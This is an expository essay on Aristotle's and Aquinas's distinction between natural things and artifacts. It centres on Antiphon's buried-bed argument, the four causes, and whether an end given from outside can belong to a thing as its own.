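# Antiphon's Buried Bed and Aquinas on Whether Made Things Have Ends of Their Own

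## What do nature, art, form and end mean in this debate?

Philosophers who follow Aristotle divide physical things into natural things, such as trees, dogs and stones, and artifacts, such as beds, knives and clocks, which get their form from a maker's skill. An oak takes up water, thickens, drops acorns and closes over a wound in its bark without anyone arranging it. A bed built from oak planks holds a sleeper off the floor because a carpenter cut and joined the planks for that use, and somebody has to tighten the joints when they work loose. The material is nearly the same in both, so philosophers ask what the oak has that the bed lacks, and whether anything people make could ever have it. For most of its history the second question concerned furniture and statues. It now also concerns learning systems, which are machines whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or reward rather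 than from rules a programmer wrote.

The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BCE) distinguished nature from art in the second book of his *Physics*. Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar and theologian, wrote a passage-by-passage commentary on that work and took much of his own vocabulary from it. Philosophers and theologians who still argue from Aquinas's principles are called Thomists. One of them, the American philosopher Edward Feser, wrote *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* (2023), which includes computers among its examples of artifacts, alongside tables, paintings and automobiles. The debate's best-known image, a buried bed that sends up a shoot, comes from Antiphon, a Greek thinker who lived before Aristotle. The image is hard to judge without the terms defined below.

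### Matter, form and the four causes

Aristotle developed the ideas of matter and form by thinking about change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016), his theory holds that any change involves something that underlies it, a lack, and a form that replaces the lack. When Socrates learns the flute, he underlies the change, first lacking musical skill and then having it. When a sculptor casts a statue, the bronze underlies the change and gains a shape it did not have. In cases like the statue, matter is the stuff that can take on a form. The term is relative, since bricks are the matter of a house and clay is the matter of the bricks.

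A thing's form is what it is to be that kind of thing. A statue's form may be roughly its shape, but the form of an animal or a plant includes what it can do. A marble man has a human shape but not the human form, because it cannot eat, grow, perceive or think.

Socrates the flute player is still Socrates. Aristotelians call that sort of change accidental, because a thing that already exists gains or loses a feature. Birth and death are different, since a man begins or ceases to exist, and they call this substantial change. A substance, in this vocabulary, is a thing that exists in its own right and is one thing by its own form, such as a dog or an oak. (Aristotle often explains change with houses and statues, which he does not regard as substances in the strict sense. Their matter is just easier to point to.)

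The two sorts of change go with two sorts of form. Aquinas says in *Summa Theologiae* that an accidental form makes a thing "such" but does not make it exist "simply". Heat, for example, makes existing water hot. A substantial form makes a thing exist as the kind of substance it is, so without the form of an oak there would be no oak, only some other stuff. Aquinas normally counts an artificial form, the arrangement a maker gives to materials, as accidental. In the second book of his commentary, *The Principles of Natural Science*, he remarks that the form of a knife comes to iron that already exists.

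Feser's test for whether a thing has a substantial form is whether it has properties and causal powers that do not reduce to the sum of what its parts have and do. His example is a hammock that Tarzan ties from living liana vines. The hammock's powers reduce to those of the vines, plus Tarzan's intention to lie in it. Feser holds that a vine's powers do not reduce in that way to those of its cells or molecules. Many biologists would want an argument for this claim about vines, and Feser does not give one there. The test also differs from Aquinas's definition, which concerns what makes a thing exist. A Thomist needs both the test and the definition to pick out the same things.

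Aristotle's four causes are four kinds of answer to the question "why?", so his word covers more than the modern "cause". The bed's material cause is what it consists of, the planks. Its formal cause is what makes those planks a bed and not a bench or a heap. Its efficient cause is the source of the change that produced it, the carpenter. Its final cause is its end, or what it is for, which is sleep.

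Naming the carpenter is slightly imprecise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, Aristotle thinks the most accurate answer is the skill, not the person. A woman's knowledge of casting explains the bronze statue she makes. She may also be somebody's sister, but that is only a coincidental cause, one that happens to go along with the real one. "Art" here means this skill in making, a source of change that lies outside the thing made.

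In an oak, three of the four causes are nearly the same. Its form is being an oak, the end of its growth is a full-grown oak, and another oak started the process. A bed's form and end are also close, since one can hardly say what a bed is without saying what it is for. But its maker's skill, rather than another bed, started the process.

### Aristotle's definition of nature

In *Physics*, Aristotle defines nature as a source of motion and rest in the thing to which it belongs primarily, in its own right and not by coincidence. Each phrase has a purpose, and Aquinas explains them one at a time in *Commentary on the Physics*.

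Aquinas insists that "source" is a relational word, so calling something a nature relates it to what comes from it, much as "birth" relates offspring to a parent. He thinks people who tried to improve on Aristotle by calling nature a power seated in things deserve to be laughed at.

"Motion" here includes changes of place, quality and quantity, along with the coming to be and passing away of substances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle’s Natural Philosophy*). An oak adding a ring is in motion in this sense, and so is a leaf turning brown.

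A thing can have an inner source of motion without moving itself. In *The Principles of Natural Science* Aquinas raises the objection that fire heats water from outside, so the whole source of the change seems to lie in the fire. Some of his predecessors replied that the matter must contain a faint, incomplete active power that helps the fire. Aquinas rejects this because a thing acts only so far as it is already actual, and an incomplete form is not. He answers that some things have an active source of motion within them and others have only a passive one, which is a readiness in the matter to undergo the change. In his physics, a stone's heaviness fits it to fall, but the stone is moved by whatever produced it as a heavy thing.

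But wood is also ready to become a bed, so if passive readiness is enough, bed-making should count as a natural change. Aquinas replies that the wood's potential for the form of a bed is not a natural potential. That looks circular, since "natural" is the word being explained. Aristotle offers some help later in the same book by describing natural things as those that move from an inner source to the same completion every time, provided nothing gets in the way. Acorns do this, but planks left in a shed never become a bed. We can therefore check for a natural potential without assuming the answer, though the check relies on what things regularly do.

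Aristotle adds "and rest" because he thought that bodies move to the places where they belong and stay there, as fire does when it rises. Aquinas admits that the phrase does not fit every case, since in his astronomy the heavenly bodies move naturally and never stop. He reads it as true of nature on the whole.

The words "in the thing" distinguish natural things from artifacts. A bed or a coat has an inner impulse to change insofar as it consists of wood or wool, but not insofar as it is a bed or a coat. Aquinas's example is a knife, which falls when dropped because it is iron, not because it is a knife.

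The word "primarily" covers composite things. An animal can also fall from a branch, but it doesn't fall because it is an animal. Aquinas attributes the fall to the dominant element in its body. Today we would say that a cat, like a sack of flour, falls because it has mass. The source of that motion is in the cat, but it belongs primarily to what the cat is made of.

Aristotle explains the remaining phrase, "in its own right and not by coincidence", with the example of a doctor who heals himself. The source of the doctor's recovery is the art of medicine, which is in him. If nature were simply a source of change inside the thing that changes, medicine would be part of this man's nature, and his cure would be as natural as a tree's growth.

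Aristotle replies that a man who cures himself has the art of medicine as a doctor, not as a patient, and merely happens to be both. Most patients know no medicine, and doctors mostly treat other people. Aquinas contrasts this with fire, which in the old physics rises because it is light. The lightness and the rising are always found in the same body. So for a source of change inside a thing to count as its nature, it must belong to the thing under the same description under which the thing changes.

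Aquinas then says that all artificial things are like this doctor, since none has in itself the source of its own making. The source is either outside the thing, as a builder is outside the house, or inside it only by coincidence.

The definition concerns a thing's motion and rest for as long as it exists, but the remark about artificial things concerns how they came to be. This shift matters for later arguments. Even a natural thing like an oak did not make itself. If a thing came from a workshop, we know where the source of its production was, but we need a further argument to determine whether it now has an inner source of change in its own right.

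Aristotle returns to the doctor a few chapters later for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that nature can act for an end without deliberating. The best illustration, he says, is "a doctor doctoring himself: nature is like that." The two passages are compatible. The self-healing doctor resembles nature because the source of the change is in the thing that changes, but he is not a case of nature because that source is in him by coincidence.

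### Intrinsic and extrinsic finality

The later passage introduces ends. Thomists use "finality" to mean being directed to an end, for which the more familiar word is "teleology". Finality is intrinsic when it comes from a thing's own form and extrinsic when a maker or user gives it to the thing. Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), uses the vines and the hammock again to explain the difference. A liana vine by nature tends to take in water through its roots and to grow in a certain pattern, and it does so unless something stops it. No vine has any tendency of its own to serve as a bed, so Tarzan has to impose that end.

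Because the vines in the example are alive, the hammock shows both kinds of finality. The vines keep growing toward their own ends after Tarzan has knotted them, and this growth works against his end, which is to have a place to sleep. The hammock therefore lasts only as long as he keeps pruning and retying the vines.

An end can be extrinsic without being optional or unreal. Barnes (2014) points out in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* that cutting is the end of a knife as a knife, and it explains why the knife has the form it has. A blunt knife really is a poor one. The end is extrinsic because the knife gets it from a craftsman. Aquinas adds that an artifact's end includes both a use and a user. A house is for dwelling and for the dweller, so people are in a sense the end of everything they make.

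A thing can have an end without being aware of it. An acorn is directed toward becoming an oak, and the phosphorus in a match head toward flame and heat, but Feser stresses that neither is aware of anything. On his account, most finality in nature involves no awareness, and most of it is not even biological. At the lowest of the five levels he distinguishes, finality is a cause's being directed toward its characteristic effect. Aquinas calls a thing's built-in tendency toward what suits it natural appetite, or inclination, and this does not require awareness either.

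By this standard, a thing needs fairly little to have an intrinsic end, and having one does not by itself show that the thing has a good of its own. A thing's own good is what completes or preserves it as the kind of thing it is, not what makes it useful to others. Taking in water preserves the vine, but it is hard to see what bursting into flame does for phosphorus. Feser accepts that most natural ends have nothing to do with a part serving the good of a whole. Aristotle seems to require more, since he says that "that for the sake of which" means what is best.

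For Feser, a thing's inner source of change, substantial form and intrinsic finality belong together. Its ends follow from its form, and its causal powers display both. Artifacts and mere heaps lack all three, except through their materials. If Tarzan's hammock rots, falls and happens to hold back water between two trees, it behaves like a dam, but nobody built it to be one, so it does not have even an extrinsic end.

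In a University of Ottawa thesis, Lauzon (2023) argues that Aristotle recognised cases where one thing uses another as an instrument and the relation is neither strictly intrinsic nor strictly extrinsic. Lauzon finds such cases in both the crafts and nature.

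## What does the buried bed prove?

Antiphon, whose example of the buried bed Aristotle reports in the *Physics*, was a sophist, a professional teacher of argument and public affairs. He probably lived in Athens in the last two decades of the fifth century BCE, and we know almost nothing else about his life. Another Antiphon, from the Athenian district of Rhamnus, wrote speeches and took a leading part in the oligarchic coup of 411. Scholars have disputed since antiquity whether the sophist and the orator were the same man. Gerard Pendrick, who edited the sophist's fragments in 2002, thinks they were two men, while Michael Gagarin, in a book published the same year, argues that they were one. An older argument for two was that the sophist wrote like an egalitarian, which would be odd in a man who helped to overthrow a democracy. Some scholars think a fragment discovered in 1984 rules out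 the egalitarian reading, so this argument is now much weaker.

The strength of the bed argument doesn't depend on which Antiphon wrote it, but it helps to know what kind of book it came from. In his treatise *On Truth*, the sophist sets nature against law and custom, and in one surviving passage he complains that the law dictates what the eyes may see and the mind may desire. Mouzala (2019), in *Simplicius on the principal meaning of physis in Aristotle’s Physics II. 1–3*, notes that the ancient lexicographer Harpocration quotes from the treatise's first book a phrase about rotting wood coming to life. The bed argument was probably in that book too.

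So Antiphon may have been more concerned with custom than with craft. Aristotle's Greek describes the bed's arrangement as *kata nomon*, "according to custom", which Hardie and Gaye translate with a phrase about the rules of the art. Barrie Fleet, who translated the ancient commentator Simplicius, takes Antiphon to mean that a bed is wooden by nature and a bed only by convention. According to Mouzala, Pendrick suggests that Aristotle recast this contrast in his own terms, as one between matter and form.

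### The argument step by step

Aristotle gives the argument in a few lines. With the steps that later commentators supplied, it runs as follows:

1. The nature of a thing is what stays the same while its arrangements come and go.
2. A nature generates its like.
3. The wood of a bed is there before the carpenter starts and stays there throughout the work.
4. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, wood would come up and not a bed.
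5. Therefore the bed's arrangement is incidental to it, and its nature is the wood.

Aristotle attributes only the point about sprouting to Antiphon by name. Mouzala thinks that Antiphon relied on growth and that Aristotle moved the emphasis to persistence. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas states that a nature generates its like. The idea that rot could bring wood to life sounds stranger now than it did then. The historian W. K. C. Guthrie traced the belief that life begins in decaying matter back to Heraclitus and Empedocles.

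Stavrianeas, in *Nature as a Principle of Change*, finds two separate tests here. The first is what survives when the compound perishes. A carpenter who takes a bed apart still has the wood, but burning the wood destroys the bed too. The second is what a thing would pass on if it could generate anything. Stavrianeas thinks only the second test separates artifacts from natural things, since the matter of either can survive in some sense. Aristotle also doesn't accept the first test without exception. He holds that what remains of a living thing after its death is often the same matter only in name, so that a dead hand is not really a hand.

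The arrangement is incidental to the wood, which could as easily have become a bench, but not to the bed, because the same planks in a heap are not a bed. Antiphon's conclusion sounds right only if we already assume that the thing in front of us is the wood and that being a bed is something that has happened to it.

### From beds to bones

Some thinkers took the reasoning further. They said that earth underlies wood as wood underlies the bed, so earth is the nature of wood. They also said that bone is really earth, and that bronze and gold are really water. Aquinas explains the claim about metals by the old belief that anything that melts has water as its matter. Aristotle says that each of these thinkers picked one or more of the elements (earth, air, fire and water), declared them the whole of substance, and treated everything else as only a condition of those elements. They thought the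 elements lasted forever, while bones, trees and people came and went countless times.

Aquinas credits Antiphon with this extension. Aristotle's wording is vaguer ("they say"), and Pendrick thinks Aristotle read into Antiphon a view he attributed to the earlier philosophers of nature in general. It is safer to call it the materialists' argument.

On the extended argument, wood is only earth in a certain condition, so an oak is no more a thing in its own right than a bed is. Waterlow (1978), in *Nature, Change and Agency in Aristotle's Physics*, complains that Aristotle presents two positions here without distinguishing them. The first is that an object's nature is the stuff it immediately consists of, such as the wood of the bed. The second, bolder position is that the elements are all the substance there is. Waterlow holds that Aristotle argues in this chapter only against the first, "with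 varying success", although the second is the more serious threat to his belief that an animal is one thing and not an arrangement of many. On this reading, Aristotle does not give a reasoned defence of that belief until seven chapters later, when he replies to Empedocles.

The buried bed doesn't support the materialists' extension of the argument from wood to earth. If we plant a live branch, an oak comes up, not earth. Earth may rank higher if the test is persistence, since it was there before the oak and will be there afterwards. But anyone who ranks the wood above the bed because wood would come up should, for the same reason, rank the oak above the soil.

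### Aristotle turns the example round

Aristotle keeps part of the materialists' view. In one sense, he says, a thing's nature is the matter that immediately underlies it, provided the thing has a source of change in itself. But he thinks that form is also nature, and is more properly called nature than matter is. Planks that are only potentially a bed have nothing of the carpenter's art in them yet. In the same way, what is only potentially flesh does not have the nature of flesh until it gets the form. A thing is also more properly called what it is when it actually is that thing than when it only could be.

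Aristotle then takes up Antiphon's example, writing that "Man is born from man, but not bed from bed." People deny that the bed's shape is its nature because a bed that sprouted would produce wood, not another bed. By the same reasoning, the human form must be the nature of a human being, because human beings produce human beings. Simplicius, who wrote a commentary on the *Physics* in the sixth century CE, says that Antiphon tried to use sprouting to prove that matter persists, when sprouting shows form coming from form. The shoot is new wood, not the old planks. Wood counts as matter only in relation to the bed. Taken by itself, it has a natural form, and Mouzala reports Simplicius's view that this form gives it the power to produce more wood.

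Aristotle's reply assumes that whatever generates its like is a nature. He needs this to conclude that the human form is a nature. The converse, that every nature generates its like, would only rule out the bed's shape. Antiphon makes the same assumption, since he called wood the bed's nature because wood would come up. Aristotle can therefore fairly use it against him, but a reader who never accepted Antiphon's argument could still reject it.

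Simplicius raises the further difficulty that a human being, a compound of matter and form, comes from another such compound, so by Antiphon's standard the compound should also be a nature. Aristotle had said that the compound is not a nature but exists "by nature". Aquinas explains that a nature is a source, while a man comes from a source. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it means that producing another of the same kind cannot be the whole test for being a nature, because a man passes that test and still isn't one.

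Aristotle has another argument that doesn't involve the bed. The Greek word for nature, *physis*, can also mean growth. Doctoring starts from the art of medicine and leads to health, whereas growth leads to a nature. What grows develops towards its mature form, not back to the material it started from. Philoponus, another sixth-century commentator, compared this to how we name changes of colour. We call a change from black to white "whitening", after its end rather than its beginning.

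### Aquinas on why the materialists went wrong

Aquinas thinks the materialists went wrong because they had no idea of prime matter, which is matter that has no form of its own and never exists without some form. So they took a perceptible body, such as water or fire, as the first matter of everything. But water is already something, so any further form is added to it as a knife's form is added to iron. The materialists therefore thought of every natural form, including an oak's, in a way that is correct only for artificial forms.

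According to *The Principles of Natural Science*, they were right that matter is a nature, because it is part of every natural substance, but wrong that all forms are accidents. Aquinas agrees with them about the bed itself, saying that its nature is the wood and not the bed's form.

Simplicius had already drawn a similar distinction. He says that bronze and wood lack form only in relation to the statue and the bed, since each already has a form, whereas primary matter lacks form in itself. He concludes that we should take our general rule about natural things from natural things, and not give it up because of what we notice in artifacts. In *Man from man but not bed from bed*, Scharle (2015) gives much the same diagnosis and adds that if only the elements have natures, then the regular build of animals and plants is left to chance, which is the view Aristotle sets out to refute later in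 the same book.

If this was a mistake, the diagnosis explains it well, but it doesn't show that it was one. Someone might think that carbon atoms exist before the oak, keep their character inside it and outlast it. They would reply that the oak's form really is added to things that already exist. To answer them, Aquinas would need a separate argument for prime matter, or for something like Feser's claim about the powers of the vine.

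The materialists' mistake also can't be just that they reasoned from artifacts, since Aristotle does the same a few lines later. The classicist W. D. Ross described Aristotle's opening argument for form, with its planks that are not yet a bed, as essentially an analogy from art to nature. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, argues that Aristotle even uses the ends of artifacts to establish that nature has ends. So the materialists must have chosen the wrong feature of artifacts to apply to nature. They relied on the fact that a bed's matter is already something before the bed exists, which may not be true of an animal's matter.

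### Mules, stones and machines

When Aristotle ties having a nature to generating one's like, he presumably means that the kind reproduces, not that every member does. Otherwise a childless man would have no nature. Mules are a harder case because they are nearly always sterile, so a mule neither comes from mules nor produces any. Yet a mule eats, grows and heals, so it has the inner source of change by which Aristotle defines a nature, as plainly as a horse does.

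Aristotle's theory can accommodate part of this case. Stavrianeas points out that in another work Aristotle puts a human being's generating a human being on a par with producing something of the same general sort, as when fire generates fire. That would cover the mule's parents, since a horse and a donkey produce an animal much like themselves, but not the mule, which produces no animal.

For Scharle, the mark of nature is continuous generation, in which one round of coming to be leads to the next. This regularity holds only for the most part, and odd births can fail to carry on the line. A mule is presumably one of these. But its sterility is no reason to say that its growth comes from outside it. It seems better to treat reproduction as evidence that a thing has a nature rather than as what having a nature consists in. Aristotle claims no more than this for Antiphon's example when he introduces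 it as "an indication".

Stones do not reproduce, although Aristotle counts earth among the things that exist by nature. Stavrianeas answers that Antiphon's argument does not require actual reproduction, only that *if* an artifact's matter could generate anything, the offspring would share its material and not its arrangement. A stone bench that multiplied would produce more stone rather than more benches. This answer defends Antiphon's argument but helps Aristotle less, because his reply depends on human beings actually having children and so covers only living things.

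Scharle uses the weather to try to show that lifeless things can have natural ends too. In Aristotle's account, the sun draws moisture up in summer, and the water falls again when the sun withdraws in winter. Each winter's rain prepares the next summer's evaporation, and so the next winter's rain. Summer rain has a different cause and isn't part of this cycle. On this reading, water does something like what animals do when they breed, only less regularly. The reading is ingenious, but Scharle builds it from passages in several other works and admits that most scholars limit Aristotle's natural ends to living things, or to the part the elements play in living processes. Even if the reading is right about rain, it is hard to see how it would apply to a lump of granite, which has no obvious cycle.

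The opposite problem would arise if an artifact did reproduce. Stavrianeas considers automata that reproduce themselves and denies that they would have natures. He argues that art, for Aristotle, is a human capacity that involves knowing why a procedure works, so the source of everything these machines did would lie in human intelligence. Aristotle may have agreed, but this argument gives up the test of generation. If automaton came from automaton as man comes from man, the principle Aristotle used against Antiphon would make the automaton's form its nature. Stavrianeas avoids this result only by asking where the first automaton came from.

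Papandreou thinks that whether a thing is natural depends on whether it has an inner source of behaviour once it exists, not on its origin. A gardener starts a cultivated olive tree, but the tree then lives the life of a tree and is a natural thing. A swallow's nest has a natural cause but no such inner source, so it isn't a natural thing. Papandreou nonetheless classes machines as artifacts because their power to move comes from whoever built them, which looks like an appeal to origin again. She could reply that a builder gives a machine its power to move, whereas a gardener only helps a seed use a power it already has. A machine that reproduced would somewhat weaken that reply, because the later machines would get their power from other machines.

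### Does the example assume its own conclusion?

Antiphon gives the wood the power to sprout and then observes that wood comes up. If he had imagined that the bed gained this power *as a bed*, a small bed would have come up. He never considers that possibility, so the story doesn't rule it out. On a hostile reading, the story only repeats what everyone knew, that trees grow from trees and carpenters make beds.

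Antiphon's argument does have some evidence behind it. A gardener can push a freshly cut willow stake into wet ground and get a willow, even if someone has first carved the stake into a bed leg. So we can observe that growth does not pass on a carved shape. But Antiphon assumes that whatever growth does pass on deserves to be called nature.

Aristotle would probably not mind the charge of circularity. Just before he mentions Antiphon, he says that it would be absurd to try to prove that nature exists, because we can see many things that have a nature. Waterlow describes the distinction between natural and artificial products as a piece of common sense that Aristotle does not question. Papandreou notes that scholars find it puzzling that he defines nature by contrasting it with art. The buried bed cannot persuade someone who doubts that nature and art differ, because the example presupposes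 that they do. It concerns which constituent of a thing is its nature.

A more awkward problem is that a carpenter starts with timber that someone has already felled, dried and sawn. A plank gets its straight edges from a sawmill, just as the bed gets its shape from the workshop, so the "natural" side of Antiphon's contrast is partly a product of art.

We can partly answer this by describing the plank both as wood and as something cut. It has a grain, swells in the damp and rots because it is wood, but it is two metres long because somebody cut it to that length. If a buried plank sprouted, it would not produce planks either, so Antiphon's reasoning applies equally to the plank and the bed. Papandreou makes a related point about sawdust, which results from a carpenter's work but isn't an artifact in the strict sense because nobody set out to make it. So we can't tell what a thing is just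 from the fact that a person's work has affected it.

This still leaves many cases unclear. It is hard to draw a line between what is artificial and what is not, a difficulty philosophers call the continuum problem. Katayama (2024), in *Aristotle on Artificial Products*, observes that the usual definition of an artifact, as something people make intentionally for a purpose, is rather vague. Felled timber and hedges both fit it fairly well.

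Felling also kills the tree. If what remains of a living thing after death is the same only in name, then seasoned oak is not quite what the living oak consisted of, and it has lost the power to grow. Antiphon's story has to restore that power by having the rotting wood come alive. His example therefore works best for green wood, such as the willow stake, where what sprouts is a carved part of a living plant. An Aristotelian would say that such a cutting grows by the form of a willow, so Aristotle's reply is strongest in the same case where Antiphon's experiment works best.

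### What the passage establishes about artifacts

Simplicius concluded only that nature, unlike art, makes forms that produce their like. Scharle distinguishes two kinds of regularity. A builder reliably builds houses, but no house leads to another house as one generation of animals leads to the next. Scharle reads the slogan about man and bed as repeating Aristotle's claim at the start of the chapter that nature is an *internal* source of production.

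Sean Kelsey distinguishes natural things from artifacts in another way. In a 2003 article that Stavrianeas discusses, he uses Aristotle's remarks on authority to interpret what an inner source of change is. A master rules a slave for the master's good, while a teacher directs a student for the student's good. Natural things are like the student because the good their changes produce is in them, even when something outside starts the change, whereas artifacts are like the slave because the changes in them serve something else. If Kelsey is right, reproduction does not decide whether a thing is natural, since beds that sprouted beds would still be artifacts so long as the sprouting served only the people who slept on them.

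Stavrianeas approves of how this view handles stones and other things that do not move themselves, but thinks it counts too many things as natural. If a change in the weather happens to cure a sick man, the good is located in him, yet Aristotle would call the cure spontaneous, not natural. Daedalus, who in legend escaped from Crete on wings he had made, also benefited from his flight, but flying was not natural for him. Stavrianeas instead holds that artifacts fail both conditions in Aristotle's definition of nature. They fail "primarily" because of their material, and "in its own right" because of their maker.

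None of these readings requires an artifact to be just wood in a certain shape. Among modern scholars, Christopher Shields regards Aristotle's artifacts as heaps of matter, and Aryeh Kosman and Pierre-Marie Morel hold that their forms are accidental features of the matter. Papandreou argues against all three in *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds* (2023). In the first book of the *Physics*, Aristotle lists statues and houses, along with animals and plants, among things that come to be without qualification, in contrast to a man's becoming musical. Later he says it would be absurd to call a newly built house altered. The bricks and timbers have changed, but the house is new. On Papandreou's view, a bed has a form of its own, and Antiphon, not Aristotle, claims that its arrangement is merely incidental.

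Even so, Papandreou (2023), in *The Relation Between Parts and Whole in Artefacts*, does not count beds as substances. Aristotle says that no substance consists of parts that are actually present in it, and an artifact's parts are actually present in it. Aquinas is stricter. He rejects the materialists' view of oaks and men but lets their view of the bed stand, including the claim that its form is accidental.

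## How can an end given from outside be a thing's own?

Aquinas holds that an oak has ends of its own and that God gave it those ends. But the bed's end is not its own, because it came from a carpenter, and an oak whose end comes from God seems to be in the same position. Aquinas's answer depends on an account of how one thing can direct another, which he gives in *Question Twenty-Two* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, in an article on whether all things tend to good.

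### The arrow and the stone

Aquinas argues that natural things have a built-in order toward the results that suit them. Some ancient philosophers thought that natural causes produce such results by necessity, although nothing arranged the causes to produce them. Aquinas answers, following Aristotle, that the results would then come about by chance and so would be rare, but leaves cover the fruit on a tree every year.

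Some readers will doubt that things without minds tend to ends at all. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas’s Fifth Way*, points out that causes without any purpose might account for regularity, and that William of Ockham, in the century after Aquinas, thought final causes applied only to voluntary actions. In the rest of his article, Aquinas assumes, contrary to Ockham's view, that things without minds do tend to ends, and explains how.

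A thing can direct itself to an end, as a man does when he walks to a place he has in mind, or something else can direct it, as an archer directs an arrow. Only a thing that knows an end can direct itself to it. Stones and trees know nothing, so if they tend to ends, something else must direct them.

An archer directs an arrow only by driving it, without giving it a form that would make it fly to the target by its own nature. Aquinas calls such an inclination violent, meaning that it comes from outside and the thing contributes nothing to it. But a director can also give a thing a form that produces the inclination. In Aquinas's example, God inclined a stone to fall by giving it heaviness, so it falls naturally. Aquinas says that natural things cooperate with the one who directs them and in a way go to their ends themselves, whereas an arrow is only led.

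The stone's inclination, like the arrow's, comes from outside. So for Aquinas an inclination can be a thing's own even though something else gave it, provided the thing now has it through a form. This is a fairly weak sense of "own", since it doesn't mean that the stone started its fall or could do anything else.

The examples of the arrow and the stone no longer work well. Oliver (2013), in *Aquinas and Aristotle’s Teleology*, describes an old puzzle about what keeps a projectile moving after it leaves the hand. One theory was that the surrounding air pushes it, while Philoponus thought it had an impetus. If an archer gives an arrow impetus, the arrow carries something away from the bow, and Aquinas would have to explain why this isn't a form of the relevant kind. In Newton's physics, an arrow needs nothing to keep it moving, and it drops to the ground for the same reason a stone does.

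Aquinas also thought that a thing tends more strongly to its end as it gets nearer, because it is becoming more like the end, and he used this to explain why natural motions intensify near the finish. A falling stone does speed up, but its speed depends on how far it has fallen, not on how close it is to the ground.

An acorn illustrates the distinction better, since nobody has to steer it toward being an oak.

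### Tending to good without awareness

Aquinas argues that natural things tend to whatever God intends for them, as an arrow goes where the archer aims it. God can have no end except himself, and he is goodness itself, so everything in nature tends to good. Aquinas calls this tendency natural appetite, noting that the Latin verb *appetere* means only to strive for something.

That argument works only for someone who already believes in God. Matchulat (2021), in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*, quotes another of Aquinas's arguments, which doesn't mention God. Aquinas reasons that everything that acts tends toward something definite. It would not tend toward that thing unless the thing suited it, and what suits a thing is good for it.

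The doubtful step is from what a thing tends to do to what suits it. Iron left in the rain reliably rusts, and rust hardly seems good for iron. Aquinas could reply that the rain and air act on the iron, which only undergoes the change. But then we can't discover what suits iron just by watching what regularly happens to it, and we need some other way to find out.

Aquinas says that each thing tends to a good that suits it, and that if we insist on naming a single good that all things seek, it is existence. An opponent objects that things already exist and that nothing seeks what it has. Aquinas answers that whatever exists tends to go on existing. Another opponent objects that the damned in hell would rather not exist. Aquinas replies that they want this only because it would end their misery, and that we call even the absence of an evil a good.

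Several of the other objections concern awareness. An animal has to perceive food before it can want it, so a thing that can't perceive or know anything should not be able to want anything either. Some people had answered that all things have a kind of natural knowledge. Aquinas rejects that because he thinks knowing a quality requires taking it in without physically acquiring it. An eye can see red because its pupil has no colour and can take in the red without turning red. A stone beside a fire receives heat only by getting hot, so it doesn't know heat. But a tendency requires only something real to tend toward, and a stone can have that.

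Aquinas still thinks that a thing can be directed to an end only by someone who knows that end. When an archer shoots an arrow, only the archer has to know where the target is. Nature is like the arrow, since it receives its direction from God and doesn't itself direct anything to an end.

One objection, which goes back to Plato, is that nothing can seek what it doesn't know. Someone looking for a runaway slave without knowing what he looks like won't recognise him when he finds him. Aquinas accepts this for anything that directs itself, because it has to know when it has arrived. A stone doesn't have to know that it has reached the ground to stop there. In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III*, he remarks that the target is the end of the arrow's motion as well as the archer's end, so a thing can have an end it doesn't know.

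But Aquinas holds that lifeless things can't take pleasure in anything, except in a loose sense, because pleasure involves knowing the good that one enjoys. Matchulat warns that the word "desire" can mislead English readers because it suggests a feeling, and Aquinas does not describe inclinations as felt or conscious. Matchulat thinks "directedness" is an especially good translation.

### Natural, animal and intellectual appetite

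If even fire has an appetite, it is unclear why animals should need a special power for wanting things. Aquinas takes up this question in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). He begins from the principle that "some inclination follows every form". Fire, because of its form, tends to rise and to produce more fire. A thing that can't know anything has only the form that makes it what it is, and the inclinations that follow from that form are its natural appetite. ("Every form" can't include the shape of a bed, since Aquinas thinks an artifact tends to nothing except through its materials.)

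An animal also has a natural form, but through its senses it can take in the forms of other things. A dog that smells meat receives something of the meat without becoming meat. Aquinas reasons that a thing that can receive forms in this way must also have a further kind of inclination. So a dog has a power to want what it perceives, in addition to the tendencies it has just by being a dog.

Matchulat uses a dog to show how natural appetite differs from appetite that follows perception. When its owner puts food out, the dog sees and smells it and wants to eat it, and eating it is good for the dog. But the dog may also smell chocolate and want that, though chocolate is bad for dogs. An appetite that follows perception can therefore aim at something that only seems good. On Aquinas's view a natural appetite never does this, because it follows God's knowledge rather than the animal's, and God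 is never mistaken about what is good for the animal.

A natural inclination can still fail to reach its end. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas compares deformed offspring to the mistakes of a doctor who prescribes the wrong potion. We can call the potion a mistake only because the doctor was aiming at health.

An animal has natural appetites even though it can perceive. Each of its powers has its own, so sight tends to seeing and hearing to sound. But through its animal appetite, the animal wants a thing as something that suits the animal as a whole.

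Human beings also have an intellectual appetite, the will. The intellect understands things under general descriptions, so a person can want a particular thing because it is good, or hate all thieves, including those he has never met. He can also want things he cannot perceive with his senses, such as knowledge or virtue.

Aquinas doesn't think skilled behaviour proves that an animal has an intellect. Some people had wondered whether spiders and ants must have one, because their work serves their ends so well. He answers that every swallow builds its nest in the same way and every spider its web, whereas builders make different houses because they can judge a design and change it. From this sameness he concludes that the swallow works by nature. The test is rather crude, because it depends on how closely anyone has looked at nests, but it shows how much purposeful behaviour Aquinas was willing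 to explain without supposing that the animal understands its purpose.

### The shipbuilder's timbers

A carpenter also gives wood a form that has a purpose, so why isn't a bed like the heavy stone?

Aquinas comes closest to answering in *The Governance of Things in General*, a later part of the same *Summa*. An opponent argues that things which act by necessity don't need anyone outside to govern them. Aquinas replies that God impresses natural necessity on things when he directs them to their ends, as an archer impresses motion on an arrow. He adds that what a creature receives from God is its nature, whereas "what a man impresses on ..."

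A carpenter starts with wood, so the end he gives it is an addition to the tendencies it already has. God creates a stone and its nature together from nothing, so the stone never had other tendencies for him to override. The direction he gives it can therefore belong to the stone from the beginning.

God's direction of a creature counts as natural because he gives it through the creature's form. Oliver notes that if God moved a creature to its end without its form playing any part, the motion would be violent even though God caused it.

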